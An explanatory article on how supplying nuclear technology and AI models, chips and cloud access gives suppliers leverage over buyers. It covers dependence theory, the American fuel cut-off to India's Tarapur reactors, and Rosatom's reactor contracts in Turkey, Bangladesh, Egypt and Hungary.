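# Nuclear technology, AI and power over other countries

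## Technology transfer, dependence and control

Most countries that use nuclear power or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) get some essential part of it from abroad. A country may run Russian-built reactors on uranium from Kazakhstan. A European bank may use an American firm's AI model, trained on chips that another American firm designed and a Taiwanese firm made. Buyers get things they could make themselves only slowly, at great cost, or not at all. Suppliers earn income and sometimes gain power over buyers, because they can cut off fuel, chips or access to AI models.

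Governments have understood since the United States began exporting reactors in the 1950s that supplying nuclear technology can give the supplier power over the recipient, and they have regulated the trade through treaties, inspections and conditions of sale. They adopted similar policies for AI much later, mainly after 2022, when systems that generate text and images came into wide use and the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The supplier may be a state or a firm, and is often a firm that must obey a state. Its power over the recipient depends on the terms of the deal and the recipient's alternatives.

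### What a sale hands over and what the supplier keeps

Technology transfer means passing equipment, know-how or the right to reproduce a technology to another country or firm. A single contract seldom covers all of these. In *Technological Effort in Industrial Development*, the World Bank economists Dahlman and Westphal (1982) called the phrase misleading if it suggested that a technology could arrive complete and in working order. They argued that machines and technical knowledge can cross a border, but the receiving firm has to develop the ability to use them well. Their evidence included a survey of Korean textile mills, in which each worker tended an average of 5.1 semi-automatic looms, with a standard deviation of 4.0. After statistical adjustment for the type of loom and fabric, differences in management and labour accounted for variations that averaged more than 1.5 looms per worker.

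Dahlman and Westphal divided industrial skill into four activities, in the order firms usually master them: running an existing plant, setting up a new one, manufacturing the equipment, and doing research. A recipient can stop at any point. An electricity company can run a foreign reactor for decades without learning to make its pressure vessel, and a data centre owner can operate thousands of imported chips without being able to make one. A customer who uses an AI model over the internet receives even less, because the model's parameters (the numbers set in training that determine its output) stay on the supplier's machines. Users can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model locally, but the download does not include the data, chips and experience needed to train a successor.

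A recipient may have the skill to copy a technology but lack permission to copy or resell it. The *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, which supplier governments adopted for goods with both civil and weapons uses, call for the supplier's consent to re-export the equipment "or any replica thereof". Some recipients obtain technology without consent. *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, a text of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, lists industrial espionage, diversion through third countries and reverse engineering among the ways technology moves.

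A nuclear supplier's continuing control can matter more than the goods it sells. Under a build-own-operate contract, the supplier keeps the plant. More often, it sells the plant but remains the source of fuel, spare parts and maintenance. It may also keep consent rights, which are legal powers to approve or forbid what the recipient later does. American law provides the most developed example of these rights. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), the United States must conclude a framework agreement with a country before exporting reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel to it. This is known as a 123 agreement, after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The guarantees the report lists include permanent inspections, no transfer to third parties without American consent, and American approval before the recipient enriches or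 reprocesses the material. The United States may also demand its material and equipment back if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* describes these conditions as covering all nuclear material and facilities that result from the agreement, beyond the goods originally shipped.

A government that holds a consent right needs some other form of pressure to enforce it against an unwilling recipient. Direct control over access is quicker. A firm that runs an AI model on its own computers can close a customer's account in minutes. Refusing a fuel shipment would not stop a foreign reactor that quickly, because most power reactors run for 12 to 24 months between refuellings.

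### Asymmetric dependence

The classic account of how trade becomes power is *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman. He studied how Nazi Germany arranged its trade with its neighbours between the wars. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) summarises his argument that both sides can benefit from an exchange without benefiting equally, and that this inequality is a source of power. Hirschman thought ordinary commerce between a large country and a small one could produce such power even if no government planned it.

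Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined the idea of asymmetric dependence in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They called a country sensitive if a change abroad hurts it before it has time to respond, and vulnerable if the harm continues after it has done what it can to adapt. Vulnerability is the better guide to lasting power. In these terms, dependence is asymmetric when one side could leave the relationship with much less harm than the other.

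In a hypothetical example, a buyer gets all its reactor fuel from one seller and, for simplicity, needs new fuel every month. If deliveries stop, the buyer needs 24 months to arrange a full replacement. Until then, it must generate electricity from imported gas, which costs an extra $50 million a month, while the seller loses $5 million a month in profit. Over the 24 months, a complete cut-off costs the buyer $1,200 million and the seller $120 million. If the buyer believes the seller's threat to stop deliveries, it should prefer any concession that costs it less than $1,200 million.

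If the buyer stores enough fuel for 12 months of normal operation, it has to pay for gas only in the remaining 12 months, which halves its loss. Alternatively, the buyer can approve a second supplier who can immediately provide half the fuel at an extra cost of $2 million a month. Together, the two measures reduce the loss far more than either alone, because a 12-month store lasts 24 months when it covers only half the need.

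| Buyer's preparation | Buyer's loss | Seller's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200 million | $120 million |
| 12-month store | $600 million | $120 million |
| Second supplier for half the fuel | $648 million | $120 million |
| Both | $48 million | $120 million |

In the last row, the seller has more to lose than the buyer. The figures exclude the cost of keeping the store and approving the second supplier, since the buyer pays it whether or not the seller cuts off supply. The seller may also lose other customers. If one as large as the buyer is worried by the cut-off and signs a ten-year contract elsewhere, the seller loses another $600 million.

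Real leverage probably falls faster than in this example, which treats every lost unit of electricity as equally harmful. A buyer with a small alternative supply can send it where a shortage would do the most harm. Clayton and colleagues argue that a supplier with 95 percent of an essential input can dictate terms, and that at 85 percent its leverage "dissipates rapidly". They point to Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after the sanctions of 2014. The much larger financial sanctions of 2022 then hurt it less than many expected. In the research paper behind the article, Clayton and colleagues estimate that countries could gain much of the available security by finding other sources for a few key inputs, with little overall loss of trade. A supplier has more leverage when it controls several things at once, because a country that takes a loan, a power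 station and manufactured goods from the same government could lose all of them in one dispute.

R. Harrison Wagner's *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) raises a serious objection to this whole line of reasoning. Wagner, a political scientist, used bargaining theory to show that unequal dependence does not by itself produce political influence. The seller in the example could use its strong position simply to raise the price. Every extra dollar it charges reduces what the buyer would lose if the trade ended, and a seller that has taken its whole advantage in money has no threat left to win a vote at the United Nations or a military base. Influence therefore costs the supplier income. It arises only where both sides do better by exchanging economic benefits for political concessions than by bargaining over the economic gains alone, and Wagner found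 that this does not depend on how unequal the relationship is. The model assumes two parties that fully know each other's interests, which real governments do not. It still suggests that cheap loans and generous terms may be better signs of political purpose than a high market share. Hirschman also came to think, for different reasons, that his 1945 book had overstated the effect.

### Chokepoints and networks

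Hirschman's theory concerns pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) applies the argument to networks in which many countries depend on the same few central hubs. Companies create hubs for commercial reasons, since a service often becomes more useful as more people join it and cheaper as it grows. A government with authority over a hub can use it for purposes its builders did not intend.

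Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without access had great difficulty making international payments. A state that controls such a hub can shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. The second name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate. A cloud company can similarly close an account, and it holds records of who used how much computing and when.

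These powers depend on a government's legal authority over the hub and on domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders, as well as on location. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its European allies together could monitor and block bank messages. The United States could collect information from internet traffic without its allies' help, but it had no domestic institutions through which to demand that other countries be cut off. Their theory excludes ordinary commodities with many sellers. A reactor contract fits the theory only in part, because much of the dependence is between one builder and one customer, as in Hirschman's account.

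Scholars disagree about how long a hub keeps its position. Keohane and Nye expected a hub's advantage to shrink as competitors entered the market. Farrell and Newman answered that hubs reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term, because a rival has to persuade many users to switch at the same time. Clayton and colleagues add that coercion drives customers away, so a powerful supplier can gain by binding itself to use its power sparingly.

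### The nuclear fuel cycle and the AI supply chain

Nuclear fuel begins as uranium ore. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, though some, including Canada's heavy-water design, can run on natural uranium. A conversion plant turns the mined uranium into a gas. An enrichment plant then spins the gas through long series of centrifuges, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 slightly. A fuel factory makes the enriched uranium into solid pellets and packs them into metal assemblies that fit a particular type of reactor. Used fuel goes into storage or to a reprocessing plant, which separates out plutonium and the remaining uranium.

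Uranium enrichment has far fewer suppliers than uranium mining. Kazakhstan accounts for 43 percent of uranium production, according to Siddi and Silvan's *Nuclear energy and international relations* (2024), but Canada, Namibia and Australia are also large producers. In enrichment, four groups from Russia, western Europe and China own nearly all the commercial capacity. Siddi and Silvan found that dependence on raw uranium was less controversial than dependence on the later stages. Russia's state company Rosatom leads in both enriched uranium and reactor construction. They conclude that skill matters more than ore in the nuclear industry, whereas power in oil and gas comes mainly from deposits and pipelines. A reactor also ties supplier and buyer together for decades, since planning and building can take more than ten years and operation lasts at least another thirty.

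The AI supply chain starts with chip design, in which the American company Nvidia leads. Manufacturing is even more concentrated, with Taiwan's TSMC making most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC prints their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three firms make nearly all the specialised memory that sits beside the processor. The finished chips go into data centres, which need a large, steady supply of electricity. A few American cloud companies own many of these centres. Developers train models there on large collections of data, then run the models for customers.

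Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, found that the capacity to train leading models was overwhelmingly concentrated in a few firms and countries. Training a model is expensive but each use of it costs little, a pattern that favours large producers in many industries. Marty and Warin also report the contrary view, that open data, synthetic data and smaller, more targeted models let newcomers compete. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave that view some support in January 2025, when its model nearly matched the leading American ones using less computing power. Marty and Warin judged that such savings lower the barrier to entry but do not remove it.

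Enrichment and advanced chipmaking both start from a material that many countries can obtain, but require equipment and experience that very few have. Reactors and data centres both stand on the recipient's soil and keep working for some time after deliveries stop. The AI chain differs most at its last stage, because a country can store fuel and keep using old chips but cannot store access to a model that runs on someone else's computers. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model is the closest equivalent to a fuel reserve.

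### The nuclear bargain

The danger that civil nuclear technology could be used to make weapons shaped its rules from the start. A country may want enrichment only to make reactor fuel, but the same technology can produce material for a bomb (Arms Control Association, 2026). Plutonium from used fuel presents a similar problem.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is an exchange of promises. The five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep them, but must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members agree to share equipment and knowledge for that purpose. The treaty does not mention enrichment, and governments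 still disagree about whether the right includes it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them. Each of these members must declare its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. This system, known as safeguards, is meant to detect the diversion of material in time for others to act. The agency cannot stop a violation by force, but it can report one to the United Nations Security Council.

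Exporting governments added their own rules. Under *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2000), which the IAEA published for a group of supplier states, exporters should authorise listed nuclear items only after the recipient's government formally promises not to use them for explosives. Export contracts often require both safeguards and supplier controls, so the two are easy to confuse. Safeguards inspectors verify what a country does with its fuel but cannot decide whether it receives the next shipment.

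### Questions for comparing cases

Supplier relationships can last for generations, though some end when a better offer appears. Technological lock-in occurs when a technology keeps its lead because earlier adoption has made switching unattractive, even if a rival might have been better. Political lock-in occurs when a group's power, or a set of institutions, becomes so secure that others can no longer change it. A country can depend on one reactor design for fifty years and still be free to change its government and its alliances.

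Judging how much control a supplier has requires knowing what it transferred, what it kept, which side could bear the consequences of cutting off the other, and whether either side tried. The last is hard to establish because, as Clayton and colleagues note, the most effective threats never have to be carried out. A record without cut-offs may therefore reflect either the supplier's restraint or the recipient's obedience. Often, better evidence is whether the recipient later gave way, built up a reserve, found another supplier, or learned to make for itself what it had been importing.

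## India's Tarapur reactors and the American fuel cut-off

India's first nuclear power station stands at Tarapur, on the coast north of Mumbai. In 1963 the United States promised to supply all the station's fuel until 1993, but it stopped in the early 1980s after India refused to open the rest of its nuclear programme to inspection. The reactors never closed for lack of fuel, and India never accepted the American condition. But the wider embargo that grew up around the dispute held back Indian nuclear power for years.

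### Atoms for Peace and the 1963 agreement

After the Second World War, American law kept nuclear technology secret even from allies. In a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed what came to be called Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civil nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. He also proposed the international agency that became the IAEA. Congress rewrote the law in 1954 to allow exports under agreements between governments. The United States hoped to win friends in the Cold War and to have some say in nuclear programmes that other countries might otherwise start alone.

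India benefited early from foreign nuclear technology. Canada gave it a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States sold it the heavy water that let CIRUS run on natural uranium. India then called for international bids for a power station, as the journalist Kanavi (1993) recounted in the magazine *Business India*, and chose the American company General Electric. The company built two reactors and handed them over complete in 1969, according to World Nuclear News' *World's oldest operating nuclear units back on India's grid* (2026).

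The fuel agreement, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1964), took effect on 25 October 1963 and was to last 30 years. The United States would sell India all the enriched uranium that Tarapur needed, up to a net total of 14,500 kg of uranium-235, and India would run the station only on this uranium and material produced from it. India owned the fuel, but could reprocess it at home only after both governments had determined that safeguards would work there. India also agreed to hold no more than a full load for the reactors, plus whatever extra both governments thought necessary for continuous operation, and so agreed not to build up a reserve against a cut-off.

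In two other clauses that mattered later, India promised not to use American materials or equipment for atomic weapons or any other military purpose, and the United States could suspend the agreement if India broke the safeguards. India also put on record that it accepted safeguards on the equipment only because all the fuel would be American and subject to inspection anyway. India could therefore argue that inspections should end when the fuel agreement did. In 1971 the IAEA took over the inspections.

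### The 1974 test and the new export rules

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, and called the test a peaceful explosion. The device used no Tarapur fuel, but the test showed that a country could turn civil assistance into a bomb without openly renouncing its promises. Until then, the NPT had been a marginal concern for the Nixon administration, according to *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981*.

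Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its guidelines, first published in 1978, call for safeguards, a promise of no explosive use, and particular restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. The NSG works by consensus and cannot punish a member. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences. At first the group required inspections only of the exported items and anything derived from them. In 1992 it made inspection of a buyer's whole civil programme a general condition of supply.

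The U.S. Congress imposed that condition 14 years earlier, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 10 March 1978. Section 128 of the amended Atomic Energy Act barred nuclear exports to a state without recognised nuclear weapons unless the IAEA inspected "all peaceful nuclear activities" there, including plants the country had built for itself. Such inspections are called full-scope safeguards. The section made no exception for countries with existing supply agreements, but it allowed a grace period. The rule covered any application filed more than 18 months after the Act became law, and any application whose first export would take place at least 24 months after that date.

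At the time, the IAEA inspected only Indian plants with foreign connections. Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament, lists the power stations at Tarapur and Rajasthan, a fuel factory and, from 1981, a reprocessing plant. Full-scope safeguards would have added CIRUS, the source of the plutonium for the 1974 test. India would have had to either give up its means of making more bombs or openly declare a military programme.

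India also objected on legal grounds. In a parliamentary debate of April 1981, recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), the foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, argued that the 1963 agreement had the force of a treaty and that an American law of 1978 could not change it. The agreement's wording gives his argument some support. It makes equipment exports subject to each country's laws and licence requirements, but the fuel clause contains no such phrase and leaves the details to a sales contract. International law does not generally accept a state's own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty. American courts, however, apply a later statute over an earlier agreement, and no fuel could leave the United States without an American licence.

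### How the 1980 shipment passed Congress

Deliveries had been slowing since 1975, when the United States changed its licensing procedures. Two weeks after the Act became law, Prime Minister Morarji Desai told parliament that India needed 17 to 21 tonnes of enriched uranium a year. The shortage had already forced Tarapur to reduce its output. Desai said in the same debate (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States to Put off Release of Enriched Uranium*, 1978) that India could have had plenty of fuel at once by signing the NPT, but he refused to sign: "Even if Tarapur has to close, I am not going to do it."

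Under the 1978 Act, fuel exports needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency. If the commission could not approve one, the president could authorise the export by executive order, on the ground that refusal would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. Congress could then stop the export only if both chambers voted to do so within 60 days in session.

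India's applications of September 1978 and August 1979 went through this whole procedure. Together they covered 39,718 kg of uranium, about two years' supply. The commission rejected them on 16 May 1980, by 5 votes to 0 according to the environmental group LCV's *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980). The commission held that the grace period had run out. The State Department disagreed, because India had filed both applications before the deadline of 10 September 1979 and the first shipment under each had reasonably been planned to take place before 10 March 1980.

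President Jimmy Carter overruled the commission on 19 June. He told Congress in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980) that a refusal would set non-proliferation back. India might claim that the United States had broken the agreement and freed it to reprocess the fuel already at Tarapur, and American controls over that fuel might lapse. The used fuel therefore gave India a hold over its supplier. Desai had already said in 1978 that an American refusal would release India from its own restrictions. Each government had a reason to avoid being the one that ended the agreement. Carter also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

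The foreign affairs committees of both chambers nevertheless voted against the shipment. To win over the Senate, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie promised in writing to hold back the second half until Tarapur needed it, to consult Congress first, and to cancel it if India tested another device. The notes to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* (1980) include the exchange. On 18 September the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the export. On 24 September the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let it go ahead, after Carter had telephoned wavering senators from his aircraft, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the votes. If one senator had switched sides, the vote would have been tied, which would also have defeated the resolution to block the export.

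The first shipment arrived, but the second never did. Rao had told Muskie in October that India needed the second at once because Tarapur was running below capacity (Muskie, 1980, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*).

### France takes over

In April 1981 an Indian delegation went to Washington to ask for reliable deliveries. American officials replied that there was no hope of further fuel under American law, and suggested ending the agreement by consent. In the Lok Sabha debate that followed, the opposition member Samar Mukherjee accused the United States of using delays to extract concessions. Rao said that some delays had almost amounted to default, but he would not cancel the agreement. India kept the plant going by running it at lower power. By July 1982, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi expected the fuel to last until 1984, according to *Nuclear Fuel for Atomic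 Power Stations* (1982), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house.

That month the United States proposed that France take its place as supplier. France had not joined the NPT, and neither its law nor the NSG's rules yet required full-scope safeguards. Rao announced the arrangement in the Rajya Sabha on 13 August (*Recent visit of Prime Minister to United States of America and Japan*, 1982). French fuel would come under IAEA inspection, and the 1963 agreement would otherwise stay in force until 1993. India still claimed the right to start reprocessing when it chose, and the United States still denied that India had this right.

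France then asked for some safeguards to continue after 1993. Rao told the upper house in October that India would rather do without French fuel than accept this (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). India and the United States amended their agreement on 30 November 1982. *Indo-French Ties*, an Indian editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, described the French terms as the same as the American ones had been. Another editorial, *Making A Mess*, criticised Delhi for releasing the Americans from their obligation without first settling the reprocessing question.

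The United States had given up its control over fuel but kept its legal claims and some hold over spare parts. When India urgently asked for American reactor components in 1983, nine senators responded with *Senate Resolution 198* (1983), which pointed out that India was still outside the NPT. India also continued to depend on a foreign fuel supplier. Kanavi reported that France stopped deliveries when the agreement expired in October 1993 because India would not accept full-scope safeguards. India was by then testing a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides as a substitute fuel. China supplied enriched uranium from 1995, and Russia from 2001, over the objections of most other NSG members. Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022) reported import figures in which all 56.78 tonnes of enriched fuel pellets came from Russia, for Tarapur.

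### What the cut-off achieved

On the day of the Senate vote, the White House said it was working to bring all of India's nuclear facilities under international safeguards (Carter 1980, *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India*). By that measure the policy failed. India tested five more devices in May 1998 and still keeps some reactors closed to inspectors.

One reason is that the threat was small compared with the demand. Tarapur provided little more than 1 percent of India's generating capacity in 1980, and to keep it at full power India would have had to give up its option to build nuclear weapons. Hardly any government would make that exchange, and an Indian government that made it under foreign pressure would have had to defend it in parliament. India could also buy fuel elsewhere, as long as one exporter applied looser rules than the United States.

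Those who argue that the American cut-off failed usually cite India's later self-reliance. In June 2026 both Tarapur reactors were supplying power again after India's state nuclear company overhauled them and replaced the pipes that carry cooling water around the reactor. The regulator cleared the second reactor to run for another ten years. Ajit Kumar Mohanty, the head of India's atomic energy department, presented this as a move from "technology acquisition to technological self-reliance", according to IANS's *Primary coolant pump test facility inaugurated at Tarapur atomic power station* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Start-up milestones for Indian plants* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the regulator let the same company begin starting up a 700-megawatt reactor in Rajasthan. The cut-off was only partly responsible for this self-reliance. India had chosen heavy-water reactors, which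 run on natural uranium, before 1974. It learned to build them alone mainly because Canada, which had supplied the design, withdrew after India's nuclear test that year.

The wider embargo did slow India down. In 1982 Gandhi assured parliament that domestic uranium was sufficient for every station except Tarapur. But by 2008 India's reactors were running at 45 percent of capacity because they lacked uranium, according to Industrial Info's *Areva to Supply 300 Tons of Uranium to India's NPCIL*, and the government expected imports to raise output from 1,800 to nearly 4,100 megawatts. Slow mining at home contributed to the shortage, but India would have felt it much less if it had been free to import. The embargo had its greatest effect on electricity, though its purpose was to restrain weapons. The shortage may also have limited how much plutonium India could make for bombs, but India's secrecy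 about its military production makes this hard to judge.

It is even harder to establish whether India's treatment deterred others. In 1976 South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant under American pressure, which included threats to its nuclear cooperation. But South Korea, unlike India, also relied on American troops for its defence. Pakistan and North Korea, which had no American power reactors to lose, went on to test nuclear weapons.

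The policy had one lesser success in that, more than a decade after the French takeover, India had not used the dispute to justify reprocessing Tarapur's fuel on a large scale. Kanavi was still arguing in 1993 that India had a strong legal case for doing so. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), an American legal brief, had argued that the United States could forbid extraction of the plutonium even after 1993. Washington avoided an open breach, which would have strengthened India's claim, by passing the contract to France.

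### Holders and non-holders

Indian politicians objected to the principle behind the rules as well as to the interrupted fuel deliveries. In the 1981 debate, member B. V. Desai complained that a few powers could make atom bombs while the NPT bound everyone else, mostly developing countries. China, which tested in 1964, counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, but India tested too late to qualify, in 1974, and could join only by disarming. A government spokesman quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate* called full-scope safeguards discriminatory because the major nuclear powers did not open all their plants to inspectors.

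The NSG added a second grievance, because exporters wrote the rules and their customers had no vote. American law was also more lenient with some customers. The 1978 Act let the president exempt a "group of nations" from the rule on consent to reprocessing for a year at a time, and presidents renewed the exemption for Euratom, the European nuclear community, until the 1990s. The consent rule was less demanding than full-scope safeguards, and the European states without nuclear weapons already accepted inspection of all their plants. Even so, Europe had years to negotiate over an existing agreement, while India had a deadline for accepting full-scope safeguards.

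Suppliers answer that the rules are unequal because the alternative is more dangerous. Each additional nuclear-armed state, however fair its claim, brings new risks of war, accident and theft. They add that nobody has a right to buy a reactor from a seller who fears how it will be used, and that the 1974 test showed how little a promise of peaceful use guaranteed. By 1983, as the U.S. Senate resolution noted, the United States and 117 other countries had joined the NPT. Nearly all of them had given up nuclear weapons and accepted full inspection, and suppliers argue that selling India the same goods without those conditions would have treated these members worse than a country that had refused to join.

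This is a good reply to the complaint about exports, but it does not answer the one about weapons, because the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament and still have their arsenals.

### The 2008 exemption

The suppliers weakened their argument when they made an exception for India. The administration of George W. Bush wanted India as a partner in Asia and saw a growing market for reactors. In November 2006 the Senate voted 85 to 12 to let the president waive the old restrictions, despite critics' warnings that this would set back non-proliferation, according to PBS News Hour's *Senate Passes U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (2006). Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until the last days before the NSG agreed on 6 September 2008 to let its members trade with India without full-scope safeguards. Bush signed the law approving a new 123 agreement on 8 October,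 and the agreement entered into force on 6 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011).

India separated its civil plants from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 existing and planned reactors under permanent IAEA inspection, and reaffirmed its commitment to a voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It did not join the NPT or give up its weapons. In a statement collected by the Delhi research institute IDSA, the Indian government described the change as the end of more than 30 years of "technology denial". NPT members without nuclear weapons could reasonably question what they had gained by forgoing them.

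India's new contracts reflected its experience at Tarapur. In its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, India stated that its consent depended on continuous access to fuel from companies in several countries and on support for a strategic reserve for the lifetime of its reactors. The 1963 agreement had provided for a single supplier and limited the fuel stock. The Indian analyst Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, objected that Washington could still suspend both fuel supplies and permission to reprocess, as it had done with fuel under the 1963 agreement.

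Uranium sellers soon gained from the exemption. Over three years, India imported about 4,558 tonnes from Kazakhstan and 2,988 tonnes from Canada, according to 2022 figures in Engineering News. Russia and France signed cooperation agreements within months. American reactor makers gained very little. In December 2011, a minister named Westinghouse and GE Hitachi among four prospective foreign suppliers, in an answer also collected by IDSA, but no American reactor has started up in India since Tarapur. The main obstacle was a 2010 Indian law that allowed a plant's operator to recover accident damages from its suppliers, a risk that private American companies would not accept. In December 2025, 17 years after the exemption, India's parliament replaced the law with one more favourable to suppliers.

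## Russian reactors in Turkey, Bangladesh, Egypt and Hungary

While American companies were failing to sell reactors to India, Russia was building them at Kudankulam, near the country's southern tip. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, builds more reactors abroad than any other supplier, and some of its customers have never had a nuclear power station before. The contracts tie buyers to Russia for decades, and many Western analysts fear that Russia will use this dependence to extract political favours. So far Russia has not cut off nuclear fuel to put pressure on a customer, and Hungary's new government is considering replacing Rosatom. But buyers who want their plants finished have had their own reasons to help Rosatom escape Western sanctions.

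### One seller for the whole programme

Rosatom took its present form in 2007. It mines and enriches uranium, makes fuel, and builds and runs power stations. It is also responsible for Russia's nuclear weapons. A country without a nuclear industry can get everything from it, including staff training, maintenance and often a loan to pay for the plant. Rosatom will also process and store the used fuel. Siddi and Silvan found that no competitor offers this in its contracts. Western reactor makers have to form large consortia to match this package, and they usually want the host country to share the cost, according to *An uncertain future for Rosatom’s nuclear technology exports*, an analysis by OSW, a Warsaw research institute.

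The Russian state provides most of the loan money, at low interest. For example, Russia agreed to lend Egypt $25 billion for its El Dabaa plant at 3 percent over 22 years. Equal yearly instalments would be about $1.57 billion each, compared with about $2.45 billion at an illustrative rate of 8 percent. If Wagner is right that suppliers give up income to gain influence, such a cheap loan could be a sign of political purpose.

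Rosatom's foreign projects also have a commercial explanation. Siddi and Silvan cite an estimate that Rosatom expects a profit of 6.1 percent on foreign projects and 2.3 percent on Russian ones. A long order book also spreads the fixed costs of its factories. The higher profit abroad may, however, depend on cheap loans from the state.

### Four contracts

All four plants use Rosatom's VVER-1200, a water-cooled reactor that produces about 1,200 megawatts. Their contracts divide ownership and risk differently.

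At Akkuyu, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, Rosatom is building four reactors under the first build-own-operate contract for a nuclear plant. Under this contract, Rosatom owns and runs the plant and sells the electricity at a guaranteed price. It also bears the financial, construction and operating risks of the project, whose cost Siddi and Silvan put at $22 billion. Turkey has no construction loan to repay, but it has little say over the work. OSW reports that Rosatom replaced a local building contractor with a Russian one, and that Russia alone decides whether to sell shares in the plant. Russia has also put billions of dollars into a power station that it cannot move, in a NATO country. Both governments protected the project during the crisis of 2015 and 2016, after Turkey shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border.

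Bangladesh owns its plant at Rooppur, about 160 kilometres from Dhaka. The contract of December 2015 covers two reactors for $12.65 billion, and Russian loans pay for 90 percent of that, about $11.4 billion. Western sanctions on Russian banks later made it hard for Bangladesh to pay what it owed. In April 2023 the two countries agreed to settle $300 million in Chinese yuan, according to *The Geopolitics of Russia’s Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS. Russia had at first refused yuan because it feared exchange losses. A Bangladeshi news report of April 2025, which OSW cites, said that Russia had given Bangladesh two more years to repay and waived a $164 million penalty.

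Egypt's contract for four reactors at El Dabaa has a similar structure but is larger. The Russian loan covers 85 percent of the cost, and Egypt was already deep in debt. Critics quoted by Siddi and Silvan worry that Egypt will fail to repay and have to make concessions in other areas, or that it will never learn to run the plant without Russian help. But Egypt has natural gas and plans much more renewable power, so it could cope with losing the plant better than a country with few alternatives.

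In Hungary, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán awarded Rosatom the €12.5 billion Paks II project in 2014. It will add two reactors to the country's existing four. A Hungarian state company owns the project, and Russia offered to lend most of the money. Work fell more than ten years behind schedule, and builders poured the first concrete only in February 2026. By then Hungary had spent more than €2 billion, including about €1.1 billion paid to Rosatom, according to *Hungary weighs breaking with Rosatom as nuclear plant build tests Russian influence* (Digges, 2026), written for the environmental group Bellona.

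Hungary also has the clearest estimates of what it would lose by leaving. Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear expert at Bellona, told Digges that a new contractor would add five to ten years, roughly the time needed to approve another design and start building. *Истина в последней станции* (Базанов, 2026), in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, put Hungary's possible loss at €3 billion, about a quarter of the contract price. Bangladesh and Egypt would presumably still owe what they had already borrowed. Turkey would mainly lose the electricity, about 10 percent of its needs once all four reactors run, and might have to compensate Rosatom.

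| Plant | Owner | Source of the money | Buyer's likely loss on leaving | First reactor, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkuyu, Turkey | Rosatom | Mainly Russia, as investor | Future electricity, possible compensation | In tests, without nuclear fuel |
| Rooppur, Bangladesh | Bangladesh | Russia lends 90 percent | Electricity, with the debt still to repay | Connected to the grid for trials |
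| El Dabaa, Egypt | Egypt | Russia lends 85 percent | Future electricity, with the debt still to repay | Under construction |
| Paks II, Hungary | Hungary | Russia offered to lend most of it | Perhaps €3 billion and 5 to 10 years | Under construction |

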